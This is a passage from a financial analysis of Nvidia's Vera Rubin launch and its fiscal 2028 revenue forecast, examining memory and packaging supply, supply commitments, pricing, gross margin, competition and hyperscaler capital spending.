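Vera Rubin has a better chance of a smooth launch than Grace Blackwell had. With Grace Blackwell, Nvidia introduced a new chip while moving many customers from air-cooled servers with eight GPUs to liquid-cooled racks with 72. Vera Rubin has new chips but keeps the same basic rack, now in its third generation, with trays that no longer need internal cables. The higher power and new memory could still cause trouble, as Nomura's cuts suggest. Kyber would be much more like Grace Blackwell, since it combines a new chip with a new, difficult rack. If it doesn't arrive until 2028, most of that risk falls outside the forecast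 period.

### Signs that the ramp is slipping

The earliest regular evidence comes from Taiwan, where listed companies, including most of the big assemblers, must publish each month's sales by the 10th of the following month. These sales are an imperfect measure of Vera Rubin output because assemblers also build servers for other companies' chips. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reported that servers for Google and Amazon were helping to cover the gap before Vera Rubin reached volume. Vera Rubin racks also cost about twice as much as the ones they replace, so an assembler's sales can rise while it ships fewer racks. Sales in early 2027 will be especially hard to interpret because the Lunar New Year holiday falls in February.

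Nvidia reports its inventories only once a quarter, and they are easier to interpret alongside revenue. A company preparing to grow 75% should be stocking up on parts. But if inventories rise sharply in a quarter when revenue falls short of guidance, Nvidia probably has chips that can't ship for lack of something else, such as memory or a working rack. The assemblers' inventories matter just as much, because Nvidia will already have booked revenue on some of what they hold.

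Longer delivery times are also ambiguous. They suggest that demand is outrunning supply if shipments are growing, which supports the forecast, but a production problem if shipments are flat. A sudden shortening of delivery times would also be worrying, because Nvidia has said that supply will be tight until at least the end of fiscal 2028.

For the Ultra, the rack is more useful to watch than the launch date. If Nvidia announced that the Ultra will ship first in the 72-GPU rack, that would confirm much of what SemiAnalysis reported but do little harm to fiscal 2028 revenue. It would be worse if Nvidia insisted on Kyber for late 2027 and customers delayed orders to wait for it, because a late midplane could then push those sales past January 2028.

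## Whether memory and packaging capacity is sufficient

Memory and packaging are the most likely limits on how many Rubin GPUs Nvidia can sell in fiscal 2028. Nomura blamed both when it cut its estimate of 2026 output. Nvidia has responded by signing supply contracts, which by 25 October totaled $390 billion, more than half the revenue it forecasts for fiscal 2028. But the contracts run for several years and memory prices are rising, so it is hard to estimate from that total how many chips Nvidia will get. Packaging capacity looks sufficient for 75% growth. Memory supply is harder to judge, and ordinary memory may be scarcer than specialized memory.

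### What goes into a Rubin GPU

A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. To produce each token, it has to read many of a language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory chips, running thousands of vertical wires through them and placing the stack right beside the processor. HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as the previous generation.

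Each Rubin GPU has eight of these stacks, which hold 288 gigabytes in total. An ordinary circuit board can't fit all the wires the stacks need into so little space, so TSMC's CoWoS process ("chip on wafer on substrate") puts the GPU's two large processor chips and its memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart to solder. Nvidia designs the GPU around all of these parts and can't replace a missing memory stack with ordinary memory.

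### Why suppliers can't expand quickly

A new clean room for making memory chips usually takes two years or more to build and bring to full production. Converting an existing line to HBM is faster, but by Micron's estimate for the previous generation, a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Converting lines therefore makes ordinary memory scarcer, and Nvidia needs a great deal of that too.

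Low yields can also limit output at a factory with plenty of space. A memory stack for Rubin has 12 chips, and one bad chip or connection can ruin it. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving stacking, 89% of stacks will work, but at 97% per layer, only 69% will. Packaging carries a similar risk with more expensive parts, because a fault at that stage can waste two finished processors and eight good memory stacks.

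Nvidia also has to approve each supplier's memory before buying it in volume. It tests samples in its own package for speed, heat and reliability, and a supplier that fails may have to change its design and start again. Samsung's previous-generation 12-layer memory passed in September 2025, about 18 months after Samsung finished developing it, according to Korean press reports. A fully equipped factory can therefore add nothing to Nvidia's supply for a year or more. Vera Rubin Ultra will probably need another round of tests in the middle of fiscal 2028.

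A few manufacturers make the machines that bond, inspect and test the parts. Delivery can take many months, and engineers then need time to install and tune the machines. Packaging companies can still expand faster than memory companies, because the wiring in an interposer is much coarser than the circuits in a chip and the factories are simpler. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and set out to double it again in 2025, partly by converting a factory that had made display panels. The memory industry's total output usually grows by about a fifth a year.

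### How many GPUs Nvidia needs

Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia has not disclosed an average price for its Vera Rubin systems. But Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes a planned data center site in Ohio where each generation of equipment could include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including the CPUs, networking and other equipment that Nvidia sells with it.

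At those prices, the $689 billion of data center revenue implied by the forecast would require 5.2 million to 6.9 million GPUs. The Ohio site won't open before fiscal 2029, so its equipment will be newer and perhaps priced differently. The result still fits the earlier estimate of 60,000 to 80,000 racks, which would hold 4.3 million to 5.8 million GPUs. Nvidia also sells other GPUs in smaller servers.

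If all of these GPUs were Rubins, they would need 41 million to 55 million stacks of HBM4. Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, the same as each GPU in a GB300 rack, so Nvidia's need for HBM should grow roughly in line with the number of racks, by up to about a third. Meeting that growth is less difficult than switching most of the memory to HBM4, which is newer and harder to make.

The increase in ordinary memory is much larger. A Vera Rubin rack has 54 terabytes of it, attached to the CPUs, compared with about 17 terabytes in a GB300 rack. If Nvidia's partners built 60,000 GB300 racks in 2026 and 70,000 Vera Rubin racks in fiscal 2028, their use of this memory would rise from about 1.0 million terabytes to 3.8 million. Phones and laptops use the same low-power type, so Nvidia has to outbid companies outside the AI industry for it.

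At Morgan Stanley's rack prices, a customer saves about $1.1 million per rack by supplying the memory modules itself, or $77 billion across 70,000 racks. Some of that is probably markup rather than the cost of the memory. Even so, ordinary memory could easily account for a large part of the sums Nvidia has promised to memory companies, although most coverage of those contracts concentrates on HBM. Nvidia doesn't pay for modules that customers supply, but those customers still have to find the memory.

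### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion on 26 July, a figure that came with a breakdown by fiscal year. They had reached $390 billion by 25 October, according to secwatch.observer. Shilov reports a wider total of $540 billion, which also includes commitments to customers.

| Fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments on 26 July 2026 |
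|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $5 billion |
| 2032 and later | $1 billion |
| Total | $279 billion |

Only 31% of the $279 billion total fell in fiscal 2028, so counting all of it as that year's supply overstates the supply by a factor of three.

The July breakdown suggests that Nvidia had already arranged roughly half to three-fifths of its fiscal 2028 supply, measured by cost. If its gross margin is between 71%, the bottom of its guidance for the current quarter, and 75%, goods that sell for $741 billion will cost it $185 billion to $215 billion. It had committed $87 billion toward that supply. Another $92 billion was due by January 2027, but the goods Nvidia sells in the two quarters to that date should cost only about $66 billion, which would leave about $26 billion of parts to carry into fiscal 2028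 and bring the total to $113 billion.

A gap of that size six months before the year began is not alarming, since Nvidia can order many parts less than a year ahead. The comparison is also imprecise, because the commitments include payments to reserve factory capacity as well as purchases of parts, and some parts that arrive late in fiscal 2028 will go into systems that Nvidia sells the following year.

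Nvidia's new commitments between July and October were well above the $111 billion increase in the total, because commitments drop out of the total when the parts arrive. The goods Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion. If it bought at least enough to replace them, its new commitments came to $140 billion or more. If 31% of the October total also falls in fiscal 2028, Nvidia has committed about $122 billion for that year, not counting parts it carries over. The share could well be lower, because most of the new commitments are for memory over several years.

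### How much of it is memory

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that Nvidia committed in the July quarter to buy up to $160 billion of memory. That figure equals the entire increase in Nvidia's supply commitments that quarter, from $119 billion to $279 billion. Nvidia said only that the increase was "primarily related to the procurement of memory", so the $160 billion probably includes some other items. It also excludes any memory in the original $119 billion. We can infer only that memory made up most of the increase, or more than $80 billion. In its commentary, Nvidia did not divide the rest between wafers, packaging and other parts.

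The contracts are mainly long-term agreements with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026). These three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM. *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's parent, SK Group, announced a partnership with Nvidia in July that includes long-term supplies of HBM4 for Vera Rubin. The $500 billion in the headline is the value of the whole partnership, including a two-gigawatt data center in South Korea, not just the memory.

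Memory makers sell HBM well in advance. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had found buyers for all the memory it could make in 2026, and Micron said in December 2025 that it had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM. If the suppliers have followed a similar timetable this year, they have probably allocated most of their 2027 output by now, and Nvidia probably secured a large share of it through its summer and autumn contracts. Rivals that need HBM4 next year, such as AMD, have to compete for what is left.

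Dollar commitments are a poor measure of quantity, however. Manufacturing Dive quotes Kress as saying in August that memory price increases had "exceeded our prior expectations" and that prices would rise further the following year. If the contracts fix prices, the money will buy a predictable amount of memory, but if contract prices follow the market, part of the rise to $390 billion could reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

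Even when a contract specifies the number of stacks, delivery depends on the supplier's yields. If the poor yields behind Nomura's cut improve over the winter, as yields of new products usually do, the three suppliers should be able to provide up to a third more HBM than Nvidia used in 2026. If one supplier runs into serious trouble, the other two have little spare capacity to make up the shortfall. Kress said Nvidia was working with all three to expand output, but a clean room started in the second half of 2026 is unlikely to produce much before fiscal 2028 ends.

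### Packaging capacity

Nvidia has also been paying packaging companies and their suppliers to expand. In October it announced deals with six of them, with the extra supply due from 2027 through 2028 (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). It added more on 17 November, the day it raised the revenue forecast. The details below come from *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Supply Chain Market, 2026), a reprint of Nvidia's press release.

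| Capacity | Planned expansion | Likely effect on fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip testing | Double between 2026 and 2027 | Large |
| Optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light, at SPIL | 15 times by mid-2027 | Large, but only for some networking equipment |
| Substrates at several suppliers | 2.5 times over three years | Partial |
| Substrates for Nvidia at Kinsus | More than 3.5 times; production starts in the second half of 2027, full addition due in the third quarter of 2028 | Small |
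| Packaging at SPIL in Taiwan | Larger capacity reserved for Nvidia by mid-2029 | Probably small |
| Packaging at Amkor in Arizona and South Korea | Agreements worth nearly $3 billion, including prepayments | Unclear |

Assemblers still have to build packaged GPUs into racks, so capacity that opens in the last months of 2027 will add little to fiscal 2028 sales. Much of what Nvidia announced on 17 November is for later years, so the announcement is not the reason for the higher forecast.

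The substrate expansion looks adequate if it proceeds evenly. Growing 2.5 times in three years is about 36% a year, slightly faster than the number of racks needs to grow. But new factories rarely expand that evenly, and Nvidia's networking products will also need some of those substrates.

TSMC remains the most important packaging supplier. In Nvidia's November release, Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that working closely with Nvidia helped TSMC prepare manufacturing capacity, but he gave no figure. Independent estimates therefore matter more for packaging than for memory, where Nvidia publishes commitments that consist largely of memory contracts.

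Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2025 that Nvidia would use about 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, roughly 60% of the world total. A Rubin package has about four times the area of the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so about 14 fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. If a tenth of the packages fail, 595,000 wafers would yield 7.5 million GPUs a year. Nvidia needs 5.2 million to 6.9 million for 75% growth, which would take 410,000 to 550,000 wafers, or 34,000 to 46,000 a month.

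On that estimate, Nvidia would already have had enough packaging in 2026 for its fiscal 2028 sales, which seems unlikely. The 60,000 racks Nomura expects for 2026 contain only 4.3 million GPUs, and Nomura says packaging is tight. Either TSMC gave Nvidia fewer wafers than Morgan Stanley expected, more packages fail, or a large share of the wafers goes into GPUs for smaller servers and into other products. The estimate is also well over a year old.

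A more cautious estimate assumes that Nvidia packaged about 5 million GPUs in 2026 and had no spare capacity. It would then need to package up to 38% more for fiscal 2028. TSMC has doubled its packaging capacity in a single year before, so packaging is unlikely to stop Nvidia from reaching $741 billion. Switching to a larger package would weaken this conclusion, because fewer would fit on each wafer. The reported cancellation of the larger Vera Rubin Ultra chip makes such a switch less likely.

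### How unused supply becomes a loss

According to GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, Nvidia's commitments help it secure capacity and customers but also expose it to more financial risk. The commitments attract suppliers because Nvidia takes on that risk. A memory company is more willing to build a clean room if Nvidia has to pay for the output even if it no longer wants it.

Most of a purchase commitment stays off Nvidia's balance sheet until the parts arrive and become inventory, valued at what Nvidia paid. Each quarter, the company compares its inventory and outstanding orders with expected sales. If it has parts it doesn't expect to use, it has to reduce their value to what it could recover. If it still has to buy parts it won't need, it records the expected loss as a liability. Both count as a cost of sales in that quarter, so they reduce gross margin then, sometimes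 long before Nvidia pays the supplier.

This happened when US export restrictions stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts that it could no longer sell there, which reduced its gross margin for the quarter from about 71% to 60.5%. Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing a later quarterly report, puts Nvidia's inventory provisions for the first nine months of that fiscal year at $3.6 billion, four times as much as in the same period a year earlier. The H20 charge was larger than the provisions because it also covered parts that Nvidia had ordered but not yet received.

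Nvidia initially expected a charge of $5.5 billion, but the charge was smaller because the company found other uses for some of the materials. In the next quarter, it sold some of the goods it had written down and reversed $180 million of the charge, which accountants call a release.

A fall in demand can do the same damage without government action. In the quarter that ended in July 2022, sales of Nvidia's graphics cards for gamers fell sharply, and the company took charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess inventory and orders, on revenue of $6.7 billion. Charges equal to the same share of revenue would have been about $23 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2027.

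The current commitments could lead to much larger losses. If Nvidia had to write off a tenth of the $390 billion, the charge would be $39 billion, about half of its operating income in the October quarter. It could easily survive that if its other sales didn't fall. But the most likely cause of such a large write-off is a slump in demand for AI hardware, which would also reduce operating income.

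Excess memory would be less risky for Nvidia than excess H20 chips were. Other companies can use ordinary memory, and Nvidia may be able to put some of its HBM4 into different products. Suppliers may also agree to delay deliveries to keep their largest customer. These options would help most if a single customer or product failed. In a general slump, other buyers would also have too much memory, and prices would fall just as Nvidia tried to sell.

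Nvidia would take write-downs if it had more parts than it could use. A fall in memory prices alone would not cause one, because Nvidia sells its systems for three to four times what they cost to make. It could pay far too much for memory and still sell the finished system at a profit.

The commitments make it more likely that Nvidia will have the parts to meet its fiscal 2028 revenue forecast. The risk of loss falls mainly on fiscal 2029. As of July, Nvidia had committed $88 billion for that year, slightly more than for fiscal 2028, and it has published no revenue forecast for it. If orders started to weaken in late 2027, Nvidia could still report 75% growth for fiscal 2028 and, in the same results, a large charge for memory it no longer needed.

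## How much of the growth is price, and what it costs

Higher prices probably account for more of Nvidia's forecast growth than sales of more systems do, mainly because a Vera Rubin rack costs far more than the Grace Blackwell rack it replaces. Nvidia is also raising its prices from the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which starts in February 2027, though it doesn't seem to have said by how much. Memory is making Nvidia's systems more expensive to build, so the company expects to keep a smaller share of each dollar of sales.

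### What Nvidia has said about prices

Kress disclosed the price increase in August, while explaining why margins would recover slightly in fiscal 2028 "as executed price increases take effect in Q1". "Executed" suggests that customers had already agreed to the new prices. On the same call, Rasgon said he assumed some of the 70% growth came from pricing, and asked for a breakdown. Huang talked about supply, the range of customers and Nvidia's rising revenue per gigawatt, but gave no figure for the price increase, according to FactSet's transcript.

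On 17 November, management said it was confident about pricing because Nvidia's hardware and software work together, but it did not rule out changing prices in response to competition, according to a Chinese report on the call, *英伟达财报电话会* (刘, 2026). Management also said that all customers pay the same prices and that those with finished sites and money in place get priority for supply. Shilov reports that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. The revision could be the increase disclosed in August or a further one.

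The closest thing to a figure for price's share of the growth is in Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, which says some customers had received notice of AI server price increases of more than 15%, tied to memory costs. It doesn't say who was raising the prices. Server makers also buy memory, and if they were passing on their own costs, that part of the increase would add nothing to Nvidia's revenue.

The price increase is probably not why Nvidia raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75%. Nvidia already knew about it in August, so the 70% presumably included it, and Kress attributed the higher forecast partly to better supply. The margin guidance fits her explanation. On the current estimate of fiscal 2027 revenue, the extra five points equal $21 billion. If they had come entirely from higher prices, with no extra costs, a 72.5% gross margin would have risen to 73.3%, but Nvidia kept its guidance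 at 72% to 73%. It could still have raised prices again if its costs had also risen.

### How price changes the number of systems needed

Revenue is the number of systems sold multiplied by their average price. For revenue to grow 75% when the average price rises 10%, the number of systems has to grow by 1.75 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or 59%. The table applies the same formula to other price increases, starting from Nomura's estimate of 60,000 racks in 2026.

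| Rise in average price | Growth in systems needed | Racks needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 105,000 |
| 10% | 59% | 95,000 |
| 15% | 52% | 91,000 |
| 30% | 35% | 81,000 |
| 57% | 11% | 67,000 |

With a 10% price rise, Nvidia would collect $741 billion for systems that would have sold for $674 billion at the old prices. The $67 billion difference is about a fifth of its forecast revenue growth.

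The average price also rises when customers switch to a more expensive product, even if no list price changes. The last row of the table shows the effect of a complete switch to Vera Rubin racks, using Wccftech's estimate that GPU cost per rack rises 57%.

Nvidia's own figures give a similar result. Kress said in August that Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data center had risen from $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. A complete switch from Blackwell to Vera Rubin would raise revenue per gigawatt by 60%, so the number of gigawatts would have to grow by only 9%. The number would have to grow more in practice, because the switch won't be complete and the $40 billion includes CPUs, several kinds of networking and Groq processors that some customers won't buy.

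Customers get a faster machine with three times as much ordinary memory, and suppliers have to make those parts, so not all of this is price in the usual sense. But the calculation shows why revenue can grow 75% without 75% more factory space or electricity, as long as customers spend much more on each site.

### Why gross margin is falling

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0% in each of the first two quarters of fiscal 2027 and 74.9% in the third. These figures leave out a few items that standard accounting includes. With those items, the third-quarter margin was 74.8%. For the fourth quarter, the company expects 71% to 72%. At 71.5%, it would make $93 billion of gross profit on revenue of $130 billion, about $4.4 billion less than at the third-quarter margin of 74.9%.

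Kress blamed memory, a market where she described "extreme pricing conditions" in August. A fall in margin from 74.9% to 71.5% means that Nvidia's costs rise from 25.1 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. If memory made up half of the original 25.1 cents, which is only an assumption, a 27% increase in memory prices would account for the rise.

Accounting delays the effect because Nvidia records the cost of a part only when it sells the product containing it. At the end of July it held $32 billion of inventory, more than the roughly $29 billion of goods it sold in the following quarter, so much of the memory in third-quarter systems was probably bought earlier at lower prices. The higher costs arrive in the fourth quarter, before the price increase takes effect, so Nvidia expects that quarter to be the low point.

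The switch to Vera Rubin may also contribute to the lower gross margin, although Kress's August explanation focused on memory. During the Blackwell launch, gross margin fell from 78.9% in the quarter that ended in April 2024 to 73.5% in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and later recovered to 75%. Vera Rubin will make up a growing share of sales this winter, while the factories that make it are still improving their yields. If the switch is part of the cause, some of the margin decline should reverse without a price increase.

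Nvidia has become less optimistic about margins over the past year. In November 2025, Kress said she was working to keep them in the mid-seventies despite rising costs, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Nvidia kept them there for three quarters and should finish fiscal 2027 at about 74%. In August 2026, it lowered its fiscal 2028 margin expectation to between 72% and 73%. Huang said Nvidia had absorbed cost increases and now decided to "rip the band-aid off", as Moriarty (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*.

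Nvidia repeated its ranges for both the fourth quarter and fiscal 2028 in November. It had just beaten its 74% margin guidance for the third quarter, helped by the mix of products it sold. So its estimate of costs had held up for three months, though the larger increases in memory costs were still to come.

Nvidia can earn as much or more on each system even if its percentage margin falls. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs $25.10 to make. If the cost rises by $3.30 and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, it still earns $74.90, but its margin falls to 72.5%, the middle of the range for fiscal 2028. If it instead raised the price by 10% and had the same 72.5% margin, it would earn $79.75. The customer would pay $10 more, almost twice the $5.15 increase in cost. This example ignores the change of product, but it shows that Nvidia could pass on all of its higher costs, and more,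 and still have the margin it forecasts.

### What three points of margin are worth

On revenue of $741 billion, Nvidia would earn $556 billion of gross profit at a 75% gross margin and $534 billion at 72%, a difference of $22 billion. To make up the difference at a 72% margin, Nvidia would have to sell another $31 billion of products, equivalent to about seven percentage points of revenue growth.

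At a 72.5% gross margin, gross profit would be $537 billion, up about 72% from fiscal 2027. That is close to the growth in revenue, so the lower margin matters less to shareholders than whether Nvidia reaches $741 billion in revenue. But the lower margin means some of the forecast revenue will only cover more expensive memory. If memory prices rose further and Nvidia passed on the exact increase, revenue would grow faster while profit stayed the same.

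### Why customers may accept higher prices

Cloud companies care more about the cost of producing a token than the price of a rack. Kress said that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, the platform in GB300 racks, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. Huang put the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $60 billion, of which $40 billion goes to Nvidia. If the other $20 billion were the same for Grace Blackwell, a one-gigawatt site with the older equipment would cost $45 billion. A site that costs a third more and produces 30 times as many tokens would cut the cost per token by a factor of about 22. Nvidia must have used a different workload or measure of cost for the larger claim, and both figures probably describe favorable cases.

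But a much smaller improvement would still justify the price for customers. If Vera Rubin doubled output per megawatt, the site's cost per token would fall by a third. If Nvidia then raised its prices by 10%, the site would cost 7% more, and the cost per token would still be 29% lower than with Grace Blackwell. Customers who are short of powered buildings have another reason to pay, since a faster machine lets them sell more from the same site.

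Rents are another sign that Nvidia could charge more. Rents for the B300, the GPU in the GB300 rack, had risen more than 60% since its launch, according to 刘. A company earning that much more from its existing machines can probably afford to pay 10% or 15% more for new ones. Nvidia allocates scarce systems by readiness and charges everyone the same price, which implies that some customers would pay more to move up the queue.

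Token prices are less encouraging. They had fallen by almost 60% since May, and a customer selling tokens needs its cost per token to fall as fast to keep the same margin. Given the site costs above, Vera Rubin would have to produce about 3.3 times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell. That seems achievable if Nvidia's claims are even roughly right, and part of the price drop may reflect customers' use of cheaper models. But AI companies may have to pass most of the savings on to their own customers, leaving less to spend on Nvidia's higher prices.

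Amazon has its own AI chip, Trainium, yet Nvidia announced in August that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by about July 2028. Nvidia's revenue from all hyperscalers, the companies best able to use their own chips, rose 23% from the second quarter to the third, faster than its revenue from other data center customers. Some hyperscalers may have been trying to get deliveries before prices rise in February, which would move sales from fiscal 2028 into fiscal 2027 and make 75% growth harder to reach.

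### Why higher prices may push customers elsewhere

A customer that designs its own chip can avoid much of Nvidia's profit. At a 72.5% margin, Nvidia keeps $29 billion of the $40 billion it charges per gigawatt. If a customer could equip a gigawatt with its own chips for half of Nvidia's price, and other costs were $20 billion, the site would cost $40 billion instead of $60 billion. It would then produce cheaper tokens if its output was more than two-thirds that of a Vera Rubin site. A 10% increase in Nvidia's prices would lower that threshold only from 67% to 63%, so the margin already in the price affects the decision much more than the increase does.

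Nvidia's largest customers for AI computing are acting on this. Vivek Arya of Bank of America noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing chips, and that OpenAI had just claimed its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that such chips typically handle only inference (running a finished model) for a single cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's for every stage of AI work and in any cloud. That flexibility helps customers that want to resell or reassign their machines, but it matters less to OpenAI, which could keep a very large number of chips busy with inference alone. The comparison with Blackwell doesn't apply to fiscal 2028, however, because Jalapeño will have to compete with Vera Rubin by then.

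Large buyers can divide their orders among several suppliers, as OpenAI has announced plans to do. Nvidia says OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of its equipment. In October 2025, OpenAI also announced plans for 10 gigawatts of its own chips, developed with Broadcom, and 6 gigawatts from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. If all those plans still stand, Nvidia has less than half of the total. Anthropic also agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's chips.

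The AMD deal came long before Nvidia raised its prices, so OpenAI must have had other reasons to want a second supplier. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if the two companies met certain targets. This was in effect a very large discount, which suggests that AMD could not win the business on its chips' price and performance alone.

AMD cannot easily avoid the memory shortage either. Its MI450 series, designed to compete with Rubin, has up to 432 gigabytes of HBM4 per GPU, 50% more than Rubin. AMD's gross margin was only about 54% in late 2025, so it has less room to absorb the cost. Custom chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a customer that wants to leave Nvidia in 2027 may find that other suppliers have little left to sell.

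Long chip development times also protect the fiscal 2028 forecast. A new AI chip usually takes two years or more to design and bring into volume production, so a company that started one in response to the February price increase would get it after the forecast period ends. The immediate risk comes from existing chips, especially Google's and Amazon's. Smaller cloud companies and enterprises can rent those or buy from AMD, but they would have to adapt and retest software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. AI coding tools have probably made that work cheaper.

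If competition did force Nvidia to lower its prices, the cut would be expensive because Nvidia's policy is to charge every customer the same. A 5% cut would take $37 billion off fiscal 2028 revenue if sales volumes did not change, reducing growth from 75% to 66%. Nvidia's costs would stay the same, so gross profit would also fall by $37 billion, and gross margin would drop from 72.5% to about 71%.

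## Whether customers plan to spend enough

The largest cloud companies seem likely to spend enough in 2027 for Nvidia to reach its forecast. To do so, Nvidia would need either a slightly larger share of their spending or nearly twice as much revenue from its other data center customers, whose plans are harder to check. Both groups also need buildings with power, which may be harder to get than funding.

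### What the largest buyers plan to spend

Five American companies account for most of this capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and the chips in them. The table shows the plans they had announced by February 2026, before later revisions.

| Company | Plan as of February 2026 | Kind of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion in 2026 | Figure |
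| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 | Range |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026 | Range |
| Oracle | About $50 billion in the year to May 2026 | Figure |
| Microsoft | Faster growth in the year to June 2026 than the year before; $37.5 billion spent in the December 2025 quarter | Direction only |

The total for these five companies is about $705 billion, using the middle of each range and four times Microsoft's quarterly spending. That figure is now well out of date. TrendForce expects the five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to spend $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The four Chinese companies would have to spend about $250 billion to account for the difference, but ByteDance, one of the biggest spenders among them, reportedly planned only about $23 billion. So the American companies have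 probably raised their plans by well over $100 billion since February.

TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%, having earlier forecast growth of 50%. It attributes the spending partly to more expensive equipment, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports, so some of the increase will not add computing capacity. S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, forecast in August that the five American companies and SpaceX would spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). Both totals are outsiders' estimates, and the companies' own budgets would be firmer evidence.

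A company that says only that its spending will grow could keep its word with growth of 10%, which would be far too little for Nvidia. Similarly, Nvidia's November release, reprinted by TechPowerUp, says Meta plans "expanded deployment" of Vera Rubin but gives no amount or date.

### Why capital expenditure is not Nvidia revenue

Much of this money does not go to Nvidia. Alphabet has said that about 60% of its capital expenditure goes on servers and the rest on data centers and networking equipment. Many of those servers contain Alphabet's own AI chips. Microsoft said that about two-thirds of its capital expenditure in the December 2025 quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. Amazon's capital expenditure also includes warehouses and delivery equipment.

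TrendForce expects global AI server revenue to approach $920 billion in 2027. Even if the nine companies bought all of those servers, about 40% of their capital expenditure would go to other things. Neoclouds and other companies will buy many of the servers, so the share going to other things will be higher.

Leases complicate the comparison. Microsoft and Meta include some leases in their capital expenditure, but not the computing capacity they rent from neoclouds. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion for capacity, and Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion. The neocloud buys the GPUs in such a deal, so Nvidia presumably counts the sale under AI clouds, even though a hyperscaler is paying for the capacity. If a hyperscaler cut its spending, Nvidia could therefore lose revenue from both customer groups.

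The timing of customers' spending also differs from the timing of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia can book revenue when an assembler receives the chips, while the cloud company usually records the finished rack weeks or months later. Chips that Nvidia sells in December 2027 may therefore not appear in a customer's capital expenditure until 2028. Spending on buildings comes much earlier. South (2026) points out in *3 Cloud Giants Are Pouring Billions Into AI* that a hyperscaler doubling its capital expenditure is committing to land, power and GPUs years before they earn anything. Heavy spending on buildings in 2026 is thus a good sign for Nvidia's sales in 2027, even though Nvidia receives none of that money.

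### What each group would have to buy

In the third quarter, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew 71% year on year to $60.1 billion, while revenue from AI clouds, industry and enterprise grew 195% to $47.5 billion. The previous quarter's growth rates were 102% and 138%, according to S&P Global (2026), so demand growth seems to have slowed sharply among hyperscalers and sped up sharply among other customers.

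Most of that change comes from differences between the year-earlier quarters. The growth rates imply that hyperscaler revenue rose from about $24 billion to $35 billion between the second and third quarters of fiscal 2026, while revenue from the other group fell from $17 billion to $16 billion. The 195% is therefore growth from a weak quarter to a strong one. Since the second quarter of fiscal 2027, hyperscaler revenue has grown 23%, faster than the other group's 18%.

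The split of revenue between hyperscalers and other customers is hard to predict. Chen (2026), in *Chart*, noted that the acceleration in Nvidia's growth up to July had come entirely from customers other than hyperscalers. But in the July quarter, revenue from those customers was 4.1% below analysts' expectations, while revenue from hyperscalers was 11.7% above expectations, according to S&P Global.

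The table divides the $689 billion of data center revenue implied by the fiscal 2028 forecast between hyperscalers and other customers in two ways. The first keeps the third-quarter mix, with 56% from hyperscalers. The second is an even split, based on Kress's statement in August that customers beyond the hyperscalers made up about half of the data center business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*). The fiscal 2027 figures use an assumed hyperscaler share of 55%, about the same as in the last two quarters.

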